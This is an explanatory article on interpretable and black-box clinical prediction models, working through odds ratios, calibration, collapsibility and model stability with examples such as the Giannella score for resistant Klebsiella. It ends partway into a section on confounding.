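# Interpretable and black-box models in medicine: what coefficients and odds ratios show about disease

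## The case for interpretable models in medicine

Clinical prediction models estimate the probability that a patient has a disease or will develop one. Doctors use them to decide whom to test, refer or treat. The Framingham score estimates the risk of cardiovascular disease, and FRAX the risk of a fracture from osteoporosis. Most of the established models are regressions. A logistic regression, the usual kind for a yes-or-no outcome, turns a weighted sum of patient characteristics into a probability, and a doctor can read its weights one by one. Newer black-box models, such as deep neural networks, can contain thousands or millions of weights, which nobody can read in the same way. Many clinicians think a regression also helps to explain a disease, while a black box only predicts it.

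In *From Klebsiella and Candida to artificial intelligence*, Giacobbe, Marelli and colleagues (2025), infectious-disease doctors in Genoa, base their argument on a decision they face on the wards. A patient is in septic shock, a state in which an infection drives blood pressure dangerously low. Blood cultures, which identify the organism, can take 48 to 72 hours, and waiting that long for effective treatment makes death more likely, so the doctor has to prescribe before knowing the cause. One possible cause is a strain of the bacterium *Klebsiella pneumoniae* that resists carbapenems, a class of last-resort antibiotics. The doctor has to estimate the risk of this strain, and leaves out the drugs that cover it if the risk is negligible. If the risk is appreciable, the doctor includes them and switches to narrower antibiotics later if the cultures show something else. In most settings, giving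 these drugs to every such patient breeds further resistance without a clear gain in survival.

For patients who already carry the resistant strain in the gut, that estimate can come from the Giannella score, a logistic regression with four predictors. *Development of a Clinical Score to Stratify the Risk for Carbapenem-Resistant Enterobacterales* (2023), the study behind the score, compared 143 episodes of bloodstream infection with 572 controls who had no infection. An odds ratio is the factor by which the odds of the outcome multiply per unit of a predictor, with the other predictors held fixed. The odds ratios were 1.65 for admission to intensive care, 1.87 for an abdominal procedure, 3.07 for chemotherapy or radiotherapy, and 3.37 for each additional body site where the strain was growing. According to the study, a carrier with none of these factors who shows signs of infection can go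 without the extra drugs.

Giacobbe and colleagues value odds ratios because doctors can use them to see which characteristics carry risk, and roughly how much, and to judge whether each association makes sense. For example, a link between gut colonisation and later bloodstream infection is plausible because bacteria may cross from the bowel into the blood, and that plausibility lends some support to a causal explanation. When an association looks strange, or an expected one is missing, the doctor has a reason to suspect bias or a recording error, which would be harder to notice in a black-box model.

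They caution that an odds ratio reflects association, not causation, and they prefer the simpler model only when it is as accurate as the complex one. Some colleagues object that clinical judgement is also a black box, since an experienced physician responds to cues she could not list, and no one rejects her judgement for that reason. They reply that one doctor's hunches probably resemble another's, while a model's predictions may not resemble a doctor's, so even a more accurate model might make mistakes that an expert would have caught. They concede that this still needs research. They also argue that consent means little to a patient if the doctor cannot explain the reasoning behind a treatment.

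The plausibility check is weaker than it sounds because it depends entirely on the reader. Readers will miss an error that fits medical expectations, and may mistake a true finding that contradicts them for an error. They also do not reliably question strange results. Ramspek, Steyerberg and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction or causality?*, describe a dementia risk score in which a high body mass index was associated with lower risk. The investigators who developed the score could see this in their model, but they reported it as a protective effect of higher body mass.

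### What makes a model readable

Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a guideline for reporting prediction studies, define a predictor as a characteristic that researchers can measure in a person or a group, such as age, blood pressure or country. The outcome is the diagnosis or future event that the model predicts. In the Giannella score the outcome is bloodstream infection with resistant *Klebsiella*, and chemotherapy is one of the predictors. Logistic regression connects the two through a single equation:

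log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

Here p is the probability of the outcome, each x is a predictor, and each β is a coefficient, the weight that the regression gives that predictor. A model with four predictors has five numbers, counting the starting value β₀, so a doctor can redo the calculation with a calculator. The model is interpretable because a person can read and check the entire calculation.

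A neural network places hidden layers between the predictors and the probability. Each layer recombines the output of the one before, so chemotherapy no longer has a single weight. Its influence runs through many weights and can change with the values of every other predictor. A model that combines the predictions of many decision trees is just as hard to follow. Both are black-box models, whose calculations are too complex for a person to trace even when every weight is known. Collins and colleagues note that such methods typically yield no simple equation, and that sometimes even the list of predictors is unclear.

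The distinction between interpretable and black-box models does not match the usual division between statistics and machine learning. Giacobbe and colleagues count logistic regression as machine learning because its coefficients come from past patients' data. The biostatistician Frank Harrell, in *Road Map for Choosing Between Statistical Modeling and Machine Learning*, argues that regression models are not machine learning. Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, call logistic regression statistical if researchers choose the predictors beforehand on clinical grounds, and machine learning if an algorithm selects the predictors and tunes the settings to improve prediction. The way predictors are chosen affects what the coefficients mean, but not whether people can read them. A logistic regression with 5,000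 predictors is harder to understand than a decision tree with three branches, whether the regression is classed as statistics or machine learning.

### Ranking patients and getting the risk right

Suppose a model estimates the risk of resistant infection for five patients in septic shock. The two who have the infection were given risks of 40% and 15%, and the three who do not were given 20%, 10% and 5%. Pairing each infected patient with each uninfected one makes six pairs, and the infected patient has the higher risk in five of them (the exception is 15% against 20%). The AUC, short for area under the curve, is the share of pairs ranked correctly, here 5/6 or about 0.83. In general, it is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

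If all five predicted risks were divided by 100, their order and the AUC would stay the same. But the patient at 40% would now have a predicted risk of 0.4%, and a doctor who trusted that number would withhold the drugs. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) makes this point with ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUC in the paper's data was 0.91 and would not change after the same division, but women at extremely high risk of cancer would then be advised against the advanced surgery they need.

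The division destroys calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10 should have the outcome. Treatment thresholds rely on this agreement. Doctors often use a 10% threshold with ADNEX, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one that a malignant tumour justifies. If patients with a predicted risk of 10% really have a 2% risk, operating on them means about 49 unnecessary operations for each justified one, far more than doctors agreed to accept.

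This happens with real models too. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, cite a comparison of two cardiovascular scores in two million British patients. The NICE Framingham model had an AUC of 0.776 and QRISK2 had 0.771, so Framingham ranked patients slightly better. But Framingham overestimated risk. At the 20% threshold it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, against 110 for QRISK2. Models can also lose calibration when they are used in a new place, since a model from a hospital where a disease is common will tend to overestimate risk where it is rare. This is a concern for resistant bacteria, whose frequency varies a great deal from place to place. With a regression, a hospital can often start recalibrating by changing β₀ alone.

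AUC and calibration both compare predictions with outcomes. A model could do very well on both with predictors that cause nothing whatever.

### Prediction, effect and mechanism

A prediction estimates how likely it is that a patient who carries resistant *Klebsiella* in her gut also has it in her blood. The effect of carrying it is how much that probability would fall if doctors cleared the bacterium from her gut. A mechanism is the physical route by which the cause produces the disease, in this case perhaps bacteria passing through the bowel wall.

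People easily confuse predictors with causes, partly because of the vocabulary. Schooling and Jones (2018), in *Clarifying questions about "risk factors"*, point out that "risk factor" covers both things that identify people in danger and things worth changing. Ramspek and colleagues give an example where the difference is clear. A model of mortality may include medication use as a predictor of death because sick people take more drugs, but that is no reason for anyone to stop their medicine. The difference is less clear in other cases. In Ramspek and colleagues' sample of observational studies from leading journals, 14 of 47 prediction studies interpreted the predictors as causes, often by suggesting that changing them would improve a patient's prognosis.

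So the claim that interpretable models help to explain disease is really a chain:

coefficient → association → effect → mechanism

For a coefficient to show how a disease works, three things must be true. The coefficient must reflect a real association in patients, rather than chance or the way clerks filled in the records. The association must come from an effect of the predictor, rather than from another factor that occurs with it. And the effect must have a biological mechanism. A coefficient is only a starting point, and establishing the rest takes other evidence, as the example of gut colonisation shows.

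Martin, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Molecular Epidemiology of Colonizing and Infecting Isolates of Klebsiella pneumoniae*, took rectal swabs from 1,765 intensive-care and cancer patients in Michigan. They studied *Klebsiella* in general, and few of their strains were resistant. Of the 406 carriers, 5.2% later developed an infection outside the gut, compared with 1.3% of non-carriers, an odds ratio of 4.06. Adjusting for recent admissions, other illnesses and platelet count barely changed the odds ratio, which became 4.01. For bloodstream infection alone the odds ratio was 5.94, but with only 11 cases the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.73 to 20.41. The association looks solid, although its size for bloodstream infection is very uncertain.

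If the bacteria travel from gut to blood, the same strain should be found in both. Martin and colleagues checked this by genetic typing. The strains matched in all seven pneumonia patients they could test and in all four with urinary infections. In bloodstream infection, the case on which the Genoa argument rests, they matched in only two of five. Five patients are too few to settle much, and a swab may miss a strain present in small numbers. *Whole genome sequencing (WGS) demonstrates high relatedness between carbapenemase-producing Klebsiella pneumoniae isolates*, a later study of resistant *Klebsiella* from Greek hospitals, found closely related strains in gut and blood, but it sequenced only six pairs. The gut route is probably right for many patients, but not obviously for all, since contaminated instruments and the hands of staff also spread the bacterium.

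The effect is even harder to measure. The direct test would be to clear the gut in half of a large group of carriers and count the bloodstream infections in both halves. But according to the abstract of a British trial, *Faecal microbiota transplant to ERadicate gastrointestinal carriage of Antibiotic Resistant Organism* (2023), there was no effective way to clear the gut. The trial gave transplant or placebo capsules to 41 people, and its main outcome was how many of those approached would consent to take part.

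In this example, at least, the odds ratio showed researchers where to look, and they learned about the route from genetic typing. A black-box model with gut colonisation among its inputs might also have led them there, but someone would first have had to find out that it relied on that input.

### Two older arguments

Statisticians were arguing about interpretable and black-box models well before hospitals had deep learning. *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (Breiman, 2001) divides statisticians into two groups. Data modellers assume a form for the process that generated the data, such as a logistic regression, and estimate its coefficients. Algorithmic modellers treat that process as unknown and look for any function that predicts well on new cases. Breiman, who had spent years as a consultant, estimated that 98% of statisticians were in the first group and placed himself in the second.

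Leo Breiman's main complaint was that conclusions drawn from a fitted model are about the model's mechanism, not nature's. If the model is a poor copy of nature, the conclusions may be wrong, however neat the coefficients look. He also argued that the data rarely single out one model. Choosing five predictors from 30 allows about 140,000 different regressions, and many may fit within 1% of the best while implying that different predictors matter. These problems arise even before asking whether any predictor causes the disease.

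Biostatisticians had defended interpretable models to Breiman by saying, "Doctors can interpret logistic regression." He replied that the goal is accurate information, and that interpretability is only one way of getting it. His evidence came from 155 hepatitis patients, of whom 32 died, with 19 predictors each. Logistic regression misclassified 17.4% of held-out patients, hardly better than the 20.6% error from predicting that everyone survives. A random forest, his own method of combining many decision trees, misclassified 12.3%. Variables 7 and 11 had the largest standardised coefficients in the regression, but a regression on those two alone did worse than predicting that everyone survives. The forest ranked variables 12 and 17 highest, and a forest using either one alone misclassified 14.3%.

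This result is a reason not to judge a variable's importance by its coefficient, but it supports black boxes less strongly than Breiman suggested. The difference between the regression's error rate of 17.4% and the forest's 12.3% amounts to about eight patients. When he ran a logistic regression on variable 12 alone, its error was 15.7%, which was better than the regression on all 19 predictors and close to the forest on the same variable. The forest's main contribution was to find that variable.

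Two of the replies the journal printed bear on medicine. Bradley Efron, a Stanford statistician, objected that prediction alone is only occasionally enough, and noted that the doctor who first analysed the hepatitis data also wanted to understand the disease. David Cox, the British statistician whose survival model is widely used in medical research, observed that many predictions concern conditions unlike those in the data. He gave the example of predicting how US cancer rates would change if doctors cut their use of X-rays by 10%. Accuracy on held-out patients does not answer that question, because it does not measure the effect of changing X-ray use.

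Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, gave the disagreement a more precise form. Explanatory modelling, in her terms, tests a causal theory, and the fitted function should match that theory as closely as possible. Predictive modelling needs only associations that hold up in new cases, so the function can come from the data with no theory behind it. The two aims also trade off errors differently. The expected squared error of a prediction has three parts:

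expected error = irreducible noise + bias² + variance

Bias is the error from using the wrong form of model, and variance is the error from estimating it on a limited sample. Someone who wants to explain a disease tries to minimise bias, while someone who wants to predict it minimises the combined error and may accept a little more bias in exchange for a larger drop in variance. Dropping a cause from the equation can therefore improve the predictions if the sample is too small to estimate its weight well. Because a causally correct model may have a lower AUC than a wrong one, a high AUC does not show that a model has the causes right.

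Shmueli also noticed that researchers mostly fit models of association to observational data and rely on theory for their causal claims. The Genoa doctors do much the same when they call gut colonisation plausible, drawing on what they already know about bacteria and bowels. Shmueli agreed that neural networks suit explanation badly, but she saw scientific as well as practical uses for prediction. Predictive models can reveal patterns that lead to new causal hypotheses. They also provide a benchmark, because if the best predictive model does far better than the accepted explanation, the theory can probably be improved a good deal.

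## How logistic regression produces an odds ratio

What a coefficient can show about a disease depends first on how it was calculated. Logistic regression works with odds, which few people use outside betting, and then with the logarithms of those odds, which are even less familiar. Both steps have a practical purpose, but they also cause most of the trouble people have with odds ratios.

### From probability to log-odds

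The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not:

odds = p / (1 − p)

A carrier of resistant *Klebsiella* whose risk of bloodstream infection is 20% has odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again (0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2). The odds and the probability are nearly equal when the risk is small, but the odds are much larger when the risk is large.

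| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | −4.60 |
| 5% | 0.053 | −2.94 |
| 20% | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 80% | 4 | 1.39 |
| 95% | 19 | 2.94 |

A weighted sum of patient characteristics can come out as any number, say −7 or 12, while a probability has to lie between 0 and 1. If a model simply added ten percentage points for each risk factor, a sick enough patient would end up with a risk of 130%. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so a weighted sum can stand for the log-odds without ever producing an impossible risk. That is why the model equation has log(p / (1 − p)) on its left-hand side. Solved for p, the same equation reads:

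p = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ))

where e is about 2.718, the base of natural logarithms. Plotted against the weighted sum, the probability follows an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Adding 1 to the sum takes a patient from 50% to 73%, but takes a patient at 1% only to 2.7%.

Logistic regression assumes that the effects of risk factors add up on the log-odds scale. Infections don't have to follow this pattern. Statisticians use the scale because it is convenient, and they have to check against the data whether it suits a given disease.

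### How the data set the coefficients

Logistic regression usually finds its coefficients by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the outcomes of past patients as probable as possible. In an invented group of 100 carriers, 10 of the 40 who have had chemotherapy develop a bloodstream infection, as do 5 of the 60 who have not had it. The model has one predictor, chemotherapy, so it needs two numbers, β₀ and β₁.

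Any pair of values for β₀ and β₁ gives each of the 100 patients a predicted risk, p. The software takes p for every patient who became infected and 1 − p for every patient who stayed well, and multiplies all 100 numbers together. The product, called the likelihood, is the probability of the observed outcomes under the model. If β₁ is 0, the model gives every patient the same risk, and the likelihood is highest when that risk is 15%. If the model gives 25% to the chemotherapy patients and 8.3% to the others, the likelihood is 13 times as high, which is the maximum for any pair of values. These risks correspond to β₀ = log(5/55) = −2.40 and β₁ = log(10/30) − log(5/55) = 1.30.

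With several predictors there is usually no such shortcut, so the software adjusts all the coefficients step by step until the likelihood stops rising. *Comparing methods addressing multi-collinearity when developing prediction models* (Leeuwenberg, van Smeden and colleagues, 2021) uses this as the base method and compares it with variants that add a penalty for large coefficients. One of these, the lasso, tends to shrink weak coefficients to zero, which drops those predictors from the model. The penalty often improves predictions, but it pulls coefficients towards zero by design, so odds ratios from a penalised model tend to make associations look too weak.

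The likelihood measures only how well the coefficients fit the recorded outcomes, so maximizing it will produce biologically absurd coefficients if they fit slightly better than plausible ones. When two predictors are closely correlated, several quite different sets of coefficients can fit almost equally well.

### Why exponentiating a coefficient gives an odds ratio

Suppose two patients, A and B, have the same values for every predictor except the first, where A's value is one unit higher. Their weighted sums differ by exactly β₁, because every other term cancels:

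log(odds of A) − log(odds of B) = β₁

A difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so:

odds of A / odds of B = e^β₁

Raising e to the power of the coefficient gives the odds ratio. In the invented data, e^1.30 is 3.67, the same as dividing the two odds directly, (10/30) / (5/55). With a single yes-or-no predictor, the regression therefore gives only what could be calculated from a table of four counts. It becomes useful with several predictors, where it estimates the odds ratio for each one among patients who are alike on the others. Medical papers often call a predictor that keeps its association in such a model an "independent risk factor", which can wrongly suggest that it causes the outcome.

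A coefficient of 0 gives an odds ratio of 1, meaning no association, and a negative coefficient gives a ratio below 1.

An odds ratio gives the change in odds for a one-unit increase in a predictor, so its size depends on the unit. *Prognostic Significance of the Relative Load of KPC-Producing Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a study that followed 80 carriers of a resistant strain, reports a ratio of 1.05 for age as a predictor of death. (This is a hazard ratio, the equivalent of an odds ratio when researchers record how soon events happen.) It can't be compared directly with the 3.07 for chemotherapy in the Giannella score, because chemotherapy is a yes-or-no predictor and the 1.05 applies to each year of age. For a 30-year age difference, the ratio is 1.05 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 4.3. If the researchers had recorded age in months, the ratio would have been 1.004, with identical predictions.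 A list of odds ratios therefore doesn't rank predictors by importance unless their units are comparable.

Multiplying like this also assumes that the odds ratio for one more year of age is the same from 30 to 31 as from 80 to 81. Researchers can relax this assumption by adding more terms for age, but then age no longer has a single odds ratio.

### The Giannella score, worked through

*Risk factors for carbapenem-resistant Klebsiella pneumoniae bloodstream infection among rectal carriers* (Bassetti and Bartoletti, 2014), the original report of the score, covers patients in five Italian teaching hospitals over two years. Its four odds ratios correspond to coefficients of 0.50 for intensive care, 0.63 for an abdominal procedure, 1.12 for chemotherapy or radiotherapy and 1.21 for each additional colonised site.

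The starting value β₀ is missing, and a useful one could not have been estimated from this study because it is a case-control study, in which the investigators decide how many uninfected patients to include. They took four for each infected carrier, so a fifth of the patients in the data had the infection, whatever its true frequency. This kind of sampling does not change the odds ratios. If investigators keep only one in ten of the uninfected patients, the odds of infection become ten times as high both for patients who had chemotherapy and for those who did not, so the ratio between the two stays the same.

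Calculating an actual patient's risk requires a baseline from elsewhere. This example assumes that a carrier with none of the four risk factors has a 5% risk. That is a guess, but a reasonable one, because LabMedica's *Rectal Colonization by Klebsiella Leads to Different Risks for Bacteremia* (2021) reports bloodstream infection in 8% to 23% of all carriers of a major type of resistant *Klebsiella*, and those without risk factors should be below the average. The patient in this example is a carrier who has had chemotherapy and in whom the strain is growing at one further site.

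1. The baseline odds are 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053.
2. The odds ratios, 3.07 for chemotherapy and 3.37 for the further site, multiply to 10.3.
3. The patient's odds are 0.053 × 10.3 = 0.54.
4. The risk is 0.54 / 1.54, or about 35%.

A doctor who took 10.3 as a multiplier of risk would get 52%. How far this shortcut goes wrong depends on the baseline.

| Baseline risk | Risk from the odds ratio | Baseline risk multiplied by 10.3 |
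|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5% | 10.3% |
| 5% | 35% | 52% |
| 20% | 72% | 207% |

The same coefficient also adds different amounts of risk to different patients. For a patient with a 5% risk, one more colonised site raises the risk to 15%, a second to 37% and a third to 67%. The odds ratio is 3.37 each time, but the risk rises by 10, then 22, then 29 percentage points. A doctor deciding about antibiotics needs to know the risk, which can't be calculated from an odds ratio without a baseline.

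The way the investigators chose the controls affects another number doctors might take from the study, the share of carriers at or above a cut-off score who have the infection. With a cut-off of 2 points on the 0-to-28 scale, 93% of infected carriers scored at or above it and 42% of the others scored below it. Of the carriers at or above the cut-off, 29% had the infection, but that figure holds only where one carrier in five is infected, as in the sample. In a hospital where 8% of carriers develop the infection, it would be about 12%.

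### Reading an odds ratio as a risk ratio

A risk ratio divides one probability by another, and it is what most people have in mind when they hear "three times as likely". Given the baseline risk p₀, an odds ratio (OR) converts to a risk ratio like this:

risk ratio = OR / (1 − p₀ + p₀ × OR)

With a baseline risk of 5%, multiplying the odds by ten multiplies the risk by about seven. When the outcome is rare, the denominator of the fraction is close to 1 and the two ratios nearly agree, so epidemiologists can often ignore the difference. When the outcome is common, the difference can be very large, and in 1999 it misled American newspaper readers.

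Schulman, Berlin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effect of Race and Sex on Physicians' Recommendations for Cardiac Catheterization*, ran an experiment with 720 primary care doctors at two medical conferences. Each doctor watched a video of an actor playing a patient with chest pain, read some test results, and decided whether to refer the patient for cardiac catheterisation, in which a specialist threads a thin tube into the heart to examine it. The actors wore identical gowns and followed the same script. Only the patient's race, sex, age, risk level, type of pain and stress-test result varied, and the researchers assigned the combinations at random. Doctors referred 90.6% of the men and 84.7% of the women, and also 90.6% of the white patients and 84.7% of the black patients. The odds ratio for referral was 0.6 for women compared with men and 0.6 for black patients compared with white patients.

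The press reported that black people and women were "40% less likely" to be referred. California Healthline's *MINORITY HEALTH*, a news digest from the day the study came out, quotes that phrase from *USA Today* and, a few lines later, the referral rates of 91% and 85% from the *Philadelphia Inquirer*, but does not mention that the phrase and the rates are inconsistent. The 0.6 is a ratio of odds, which were 90.6 / 9.4 = 9.6 for men and 84.7 / 15.3 = 5.5 for women, and 5.5 is a little under 60% of 9.6. But 84.7% is 93% of 90.6%, so women were 7% less likely to be referred.

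Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch published a correction in the same journal that July. According to Dartmouth Medical School's *Dartmouth Researchers Urge Caution in Communicating Results to Public* (1999), they asked researchers to report the actual rates and to use risk ratios instead of odds ratios. They mostly did not blame the journalists, who "simply reported what they were told". California Healthline reported that Schulman's team conceded that the concept of odds ratios had probably caused confusion.

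The odds ratio still has an advantage over the risk ratio here. The 7% compares the shares of women and men whom doctors referred. Doctors did not refer 15.3% of women and 9.4% of men, so women were also 63% more likely not to be referred. Both risk ratios are correct, and a writer can choose the one that suits the story. The odds ratio avoids this problem because its value for non-referral, 1 / 0.57, is the inverse of its value for referral, 0.57. It is safest to print the rates for both women and men, as the critics recommended.

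They also found another fault in the main model. The rates were 91% for white men, white women and black men, and 78% for black women. The model had one coefficient for race and another for sex, so it could only describe the data as if being black lowered the odds for both sexes and being female lowered them for both races. It spread a gap that appeared only among black women over all women and all black patients. In the same paper, Schulman and colleagues also fitted a model with an interaction, an extra term that lets the odds ratio for one predictor depend on another. Relative to white men, its odds ratios were 1.0 for black men, 1.0 for white women and 0.4 for black women.

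Both models are short and easy to read, and both were fitted to the same 720 answers, but they lead to different conclusions about whom the doctors treated differently. The evidence for the interaction was borderline (P = 0.06), and only two actresses played all the black women, so something in their manner could have contributed to it. But a reader who had only the two values of 0.6 would have had no reason to suspect an interaction.

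### Odds ratios change when other predictors enter the model

Suppose a treatment raises the chance of recovery from 0.1 to 0.5 in half of patients, and from 0.5 to 0.9 in the other half. The same share of each half gets the treatment, so the treated and untreated groups are comparable.

| | Untreated | Treated | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 0.1 | 0.5 | 9 |
| Second half | 0.5 | 0.9 | 9 |
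| All patients | 0.3 | 0.7 | 5.4 |

The odds ratio is 9 in each half and 5.4 in everyone together, and both figures are correct. The overall chances of recovery are plain averages of the chances in the two halves (0.3 is halfway between 0.1 and 0.5), but odds do not average in the same way because the relationship between probability and odds is curved. The difference in risk does average this way, so it is 0.4 in each half and 0.4 overall.

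The odds ratio for a whole population can differ from the odds ratio in its subgroups, even when every subgroup has the same one. Statisticians call this non-collapsibility. It is separate from confounding, where a third factor that differs between the compared groups distorts the comparison. Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki (2019), in *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework*, describe a hypothetical randomised trial with an odds ratio of 3 in men, 3 in women and 2.83 overall. Any weighted average of 3 and 3 is 3, so no weights can produce the overall figure. For risk differences and risk ratios, suitable weights always exist.

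The odds ratio for one predictor in a logistic regression can change when researchers add another predictor that is associated with the outcome, even if the two predictors are unrelated. *Making apples from oranges* points out that this happens even in an ideal randomised trial, however large. In its example trial, the odds ratio for treatment is 10 among patients with the same value of a background characteristic that very strongly influences the outcome. Leaving that characteristic out of the model lowers the odds ratio to about 1.6.

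That example is deliberately extreme. Pearce (2026), in *Collapsibility in case-control studies*, argues that the problem is usually small in practice. In his hypothetical cohort of 40,000 people, 22.5% get the disease, and adjusting for sex moves the odds ratio from 2.43 to 2.50 although sex is not a confounder. For rare diseases the change is negligible. He also shows that the problem disappears in a case-control study if researchers pick controls from everyone present at the start, including people who later fall ill, because the study's odds ratio then estimates a risk ratio. The Giannella controls were carriers without a documented infection, so the problem applies there in principle, but it is probably modest at the infection rates seen among carriers.

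Pearce's main worry is that many epidemiologists decide whether a factor is a confounder by adding it to the model and seeing whether the odds ratio changes. When the outcome is common, the odds ratio can change for purely arithmetical reasons, and the researcher then reports confounding that is not there.

No model includes everything that influences an outcome, so every published odds ratio depends partly on which other predictors were in the model. An odds ratio of 3 in one study and 2.5 in another may reflect the same biology, and neither is a fixed property of the disease.

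### Confidence intervals and small samples

A different set of patients would have given different coefficients. The standard error estimates how much a coefficient would vary from one set to another, and software calculates it from the shape of the likelihood. The more steeply the likelihood falls as the coefficient moves away from its best value, the smaller the standard error, because fewer other values fit the data nearly as well. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from e^(β − 1.96 × standard error) to e^(β + 1.96 × standard error). For chemotherapy in the Giannella score, the coefficient of 1.12 has an interval of about 0.58 to 1.67, which gives odds ratios from 1.78 to 5.29. The interval is lopsided around the odds ratio of 3.07 because it is symmetrical on the log scale. If investigators repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95%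 of the intervals would contain the true value.

For the carrier with a 5% baseline risk who has had chemotherapy, an odds ratio of 1.78 means a risk of 9%, and one of 5.29 means 22%. A doctor might well treat a patient differently at those two risks. The interval for intensive care, 1.05 to 2.59, only just excludes 1, which would mean no association. The interval for additional colonised sites, 2.56 to 4.43, is the narrowest of the four.

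These intervals account only for chance in the sampling of patients and assume that the rest of the model is right. They usually treat the list of predictors as fixed in advance. If researchers instead try many candidates, keep the ones that look strongest, and estimate their weights from the same data, the intervals come out too narrow.

Riley and Collins propose a more demanding check in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* (2023). Researchers draw patients at random from their own data, allowing repeats, until they have a new dataset of the same size. They then rebuild the whole model on it, including any selection of predictors. After doing this at least 200 times, they measure how much each patient's predicted risk varies between the models.

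Riley and Collins tried this on data from 40,830 people who had had a heart attack, of whom 2,851 died within 30 days. A logistic regression with seven predictors was very stable, with predictions moving by 0.3 percentage points on average. They then fitted the same model to a random 300 of these patients, 21 of whom had died. For a patient with an estimated risk of 50%, the estimates now ranged from 10% to 80%, depending on the version of the model.

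Extra predictors make risk estimates less stable. In a sample of 752 patients, Riley and Collins added 20 columns of random numbers to the seven real predictors. Across repeated fits, the estimate for someone with an estimated risk of 30% then ranged from about 5% to 70%. The lasso should have removed the random columns, but it kept some of them and dropped some real predictors, and its selection changed from fit to fit. As a result, it narrowed the range only to about 10% to 60%. A random forest, which is a black-box model, was less stable than the lasso on the same patients when run with default settings.

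Instability in the choice of predictors matters most when a model is used to explain a disease. *MRI-based radiomics prediction of somatostatin receptor ligand response in acromegaly* describes a logistic regression that predicts whether patients with acromegaly, a disease of excess growth hormone, will respond to a drug. The model looks easy to interpret because it has only three predictors, all measures of texture in a brain scan, but it was built from 49 patients. When the researchers rebuilt it on 1,000 resampled datasets, the three predictors reappeared in 50.5%, 27.0% and 15.5% of the versions. For 6 of the 49 patients, most versions gave the opposite prediction to the published model. Someone who built a theory of the disease on the second or third texture measure would be explaining a result that depended on which patients happened to be in the study.

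The Giannella score was developed from data with 143 infections for the four predictors in its final model, or about 36 per predictor, compared with 3 per predictor in Riley and Collins's sample of 300 patients. The predictor count should also include any candidates that investigators tried and dropped. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* cites a 2023 review in which 73% of logistic prediction models for yes-or-no outcomes had fewer patients than the recommended minimum.

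### When a regression is too large to read

Large samples remove instability, but they also encourage researchers to include more predictors. Bottrighi, Pennisi and colleagues (2022), in *A machine learning approach for predicting high risk hospitalized patients with COVID-19*, used the records of 824 patients at a hospital in Alessandria, northern Italy, to predict who would die there. The data included 43 characteristics of each patient, mostly symptoms and existing illnesses, and the logistic regression gave a weight to every one. The researchers grouped the regression with methods whose explanations a doctor could not use directly, rather than with the models they considered understandable.

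Odds ratios alone don't show what drives a model's predictions, partly because rare characteristics can get very large ones. A symptom that three patients had, two of whom died, may have the largest odds ratio although it is irrelevant to nearly all patients. A reader also needs to know how common each characteristic is.

The phrase "with the other predictors held fixed" also stops making sense when predictors overlap. One of the 43 inputs is the Charlson index, a score that adds up a patient's existing illnesses, and diabetes is both part of that index and a separate input. The odds ratio for diabetes therefore compares two patients with the same Charlson score, one with diabetes and one without. The patient without diabetes must have some other illness to reach the same score. The odds ratio still works for calculating a risk, but it no longer measures how much worse off a patient is for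 having diabetes, which is what a doctor would naturally want to know.

Interactions would make the model even harder to interpret. The catheterisation study needed just one, between race and sex. With that term included, the coefficient for being female applied only to white women, and comparing black women with white men meant adding three coefficients. Forty-three predictors make 903 possible pairs. With even a few dozen interaction terms, someone could still work through the equation with a calculator, but nobody could look at it and say what it implies about diabetes.

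Bottrighi and colleagues preferred six rules that an algorithm had extracted from the same data. The rules used little more than age, the Charlson index, shortness of breath, fever and diabetes. On patients held out from the original data, the rules classified 79.1% correctly, against 80.9% for the regression. On 71 patients from a later wave of the pandemic, both classified 76.1% correctly. The AUC on the held-out patients was 0.825 for the rules and 0.873 for the regression, a larger loss than the researchers' word "negligible" suggests.

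One advantage of the six rules over the 43 weights is that a reader can easily spot a mistake in them. As printed in the article, every rule that predicts death applies to patients whose Charlson score is at or below some limit, and three of them to patients at or below a certain age. That would mean the younger and healthier patients were the ones who died, which contradicts the article's own discussion, so the inequality signs are almost certainly reversed in print. If the same mistake had reversed a handful of signs in a list of 43 coefficients, it would probably have gone unnoticed.

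## Why an odds ratio may not measure an effect

Odds ratios may be a poor guide to what causes a disease even when a regression has enough patients, sensible units and few predictors, because they compare different people. In the Giannella score, for example, the odds ratio for chemotherapy compares carriers of resistant *Klebsiella* who had chemotherapy with carriers who did not. The effect of chemotherapy is the difference between how the same people would fare with and without it, so the odds ratio measures it only if the two groups would have had the same infection rate without chemotherapy.

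Epidemiologists use causal diagrams to judge whether an odds ratio plausibly measures an effect. In these diagrams, an arrow from A to B means that changing A would change B, and the arrows never form a loop. Two characteristics can be associated because one causes the other or because something else causes both. They can also become associated because of how researchers chose the patients or the predictors, which is harder to notice.

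### Confounding

A confounder is a common cause of the predictor and the outcome:

smoking ← diet → heart disease

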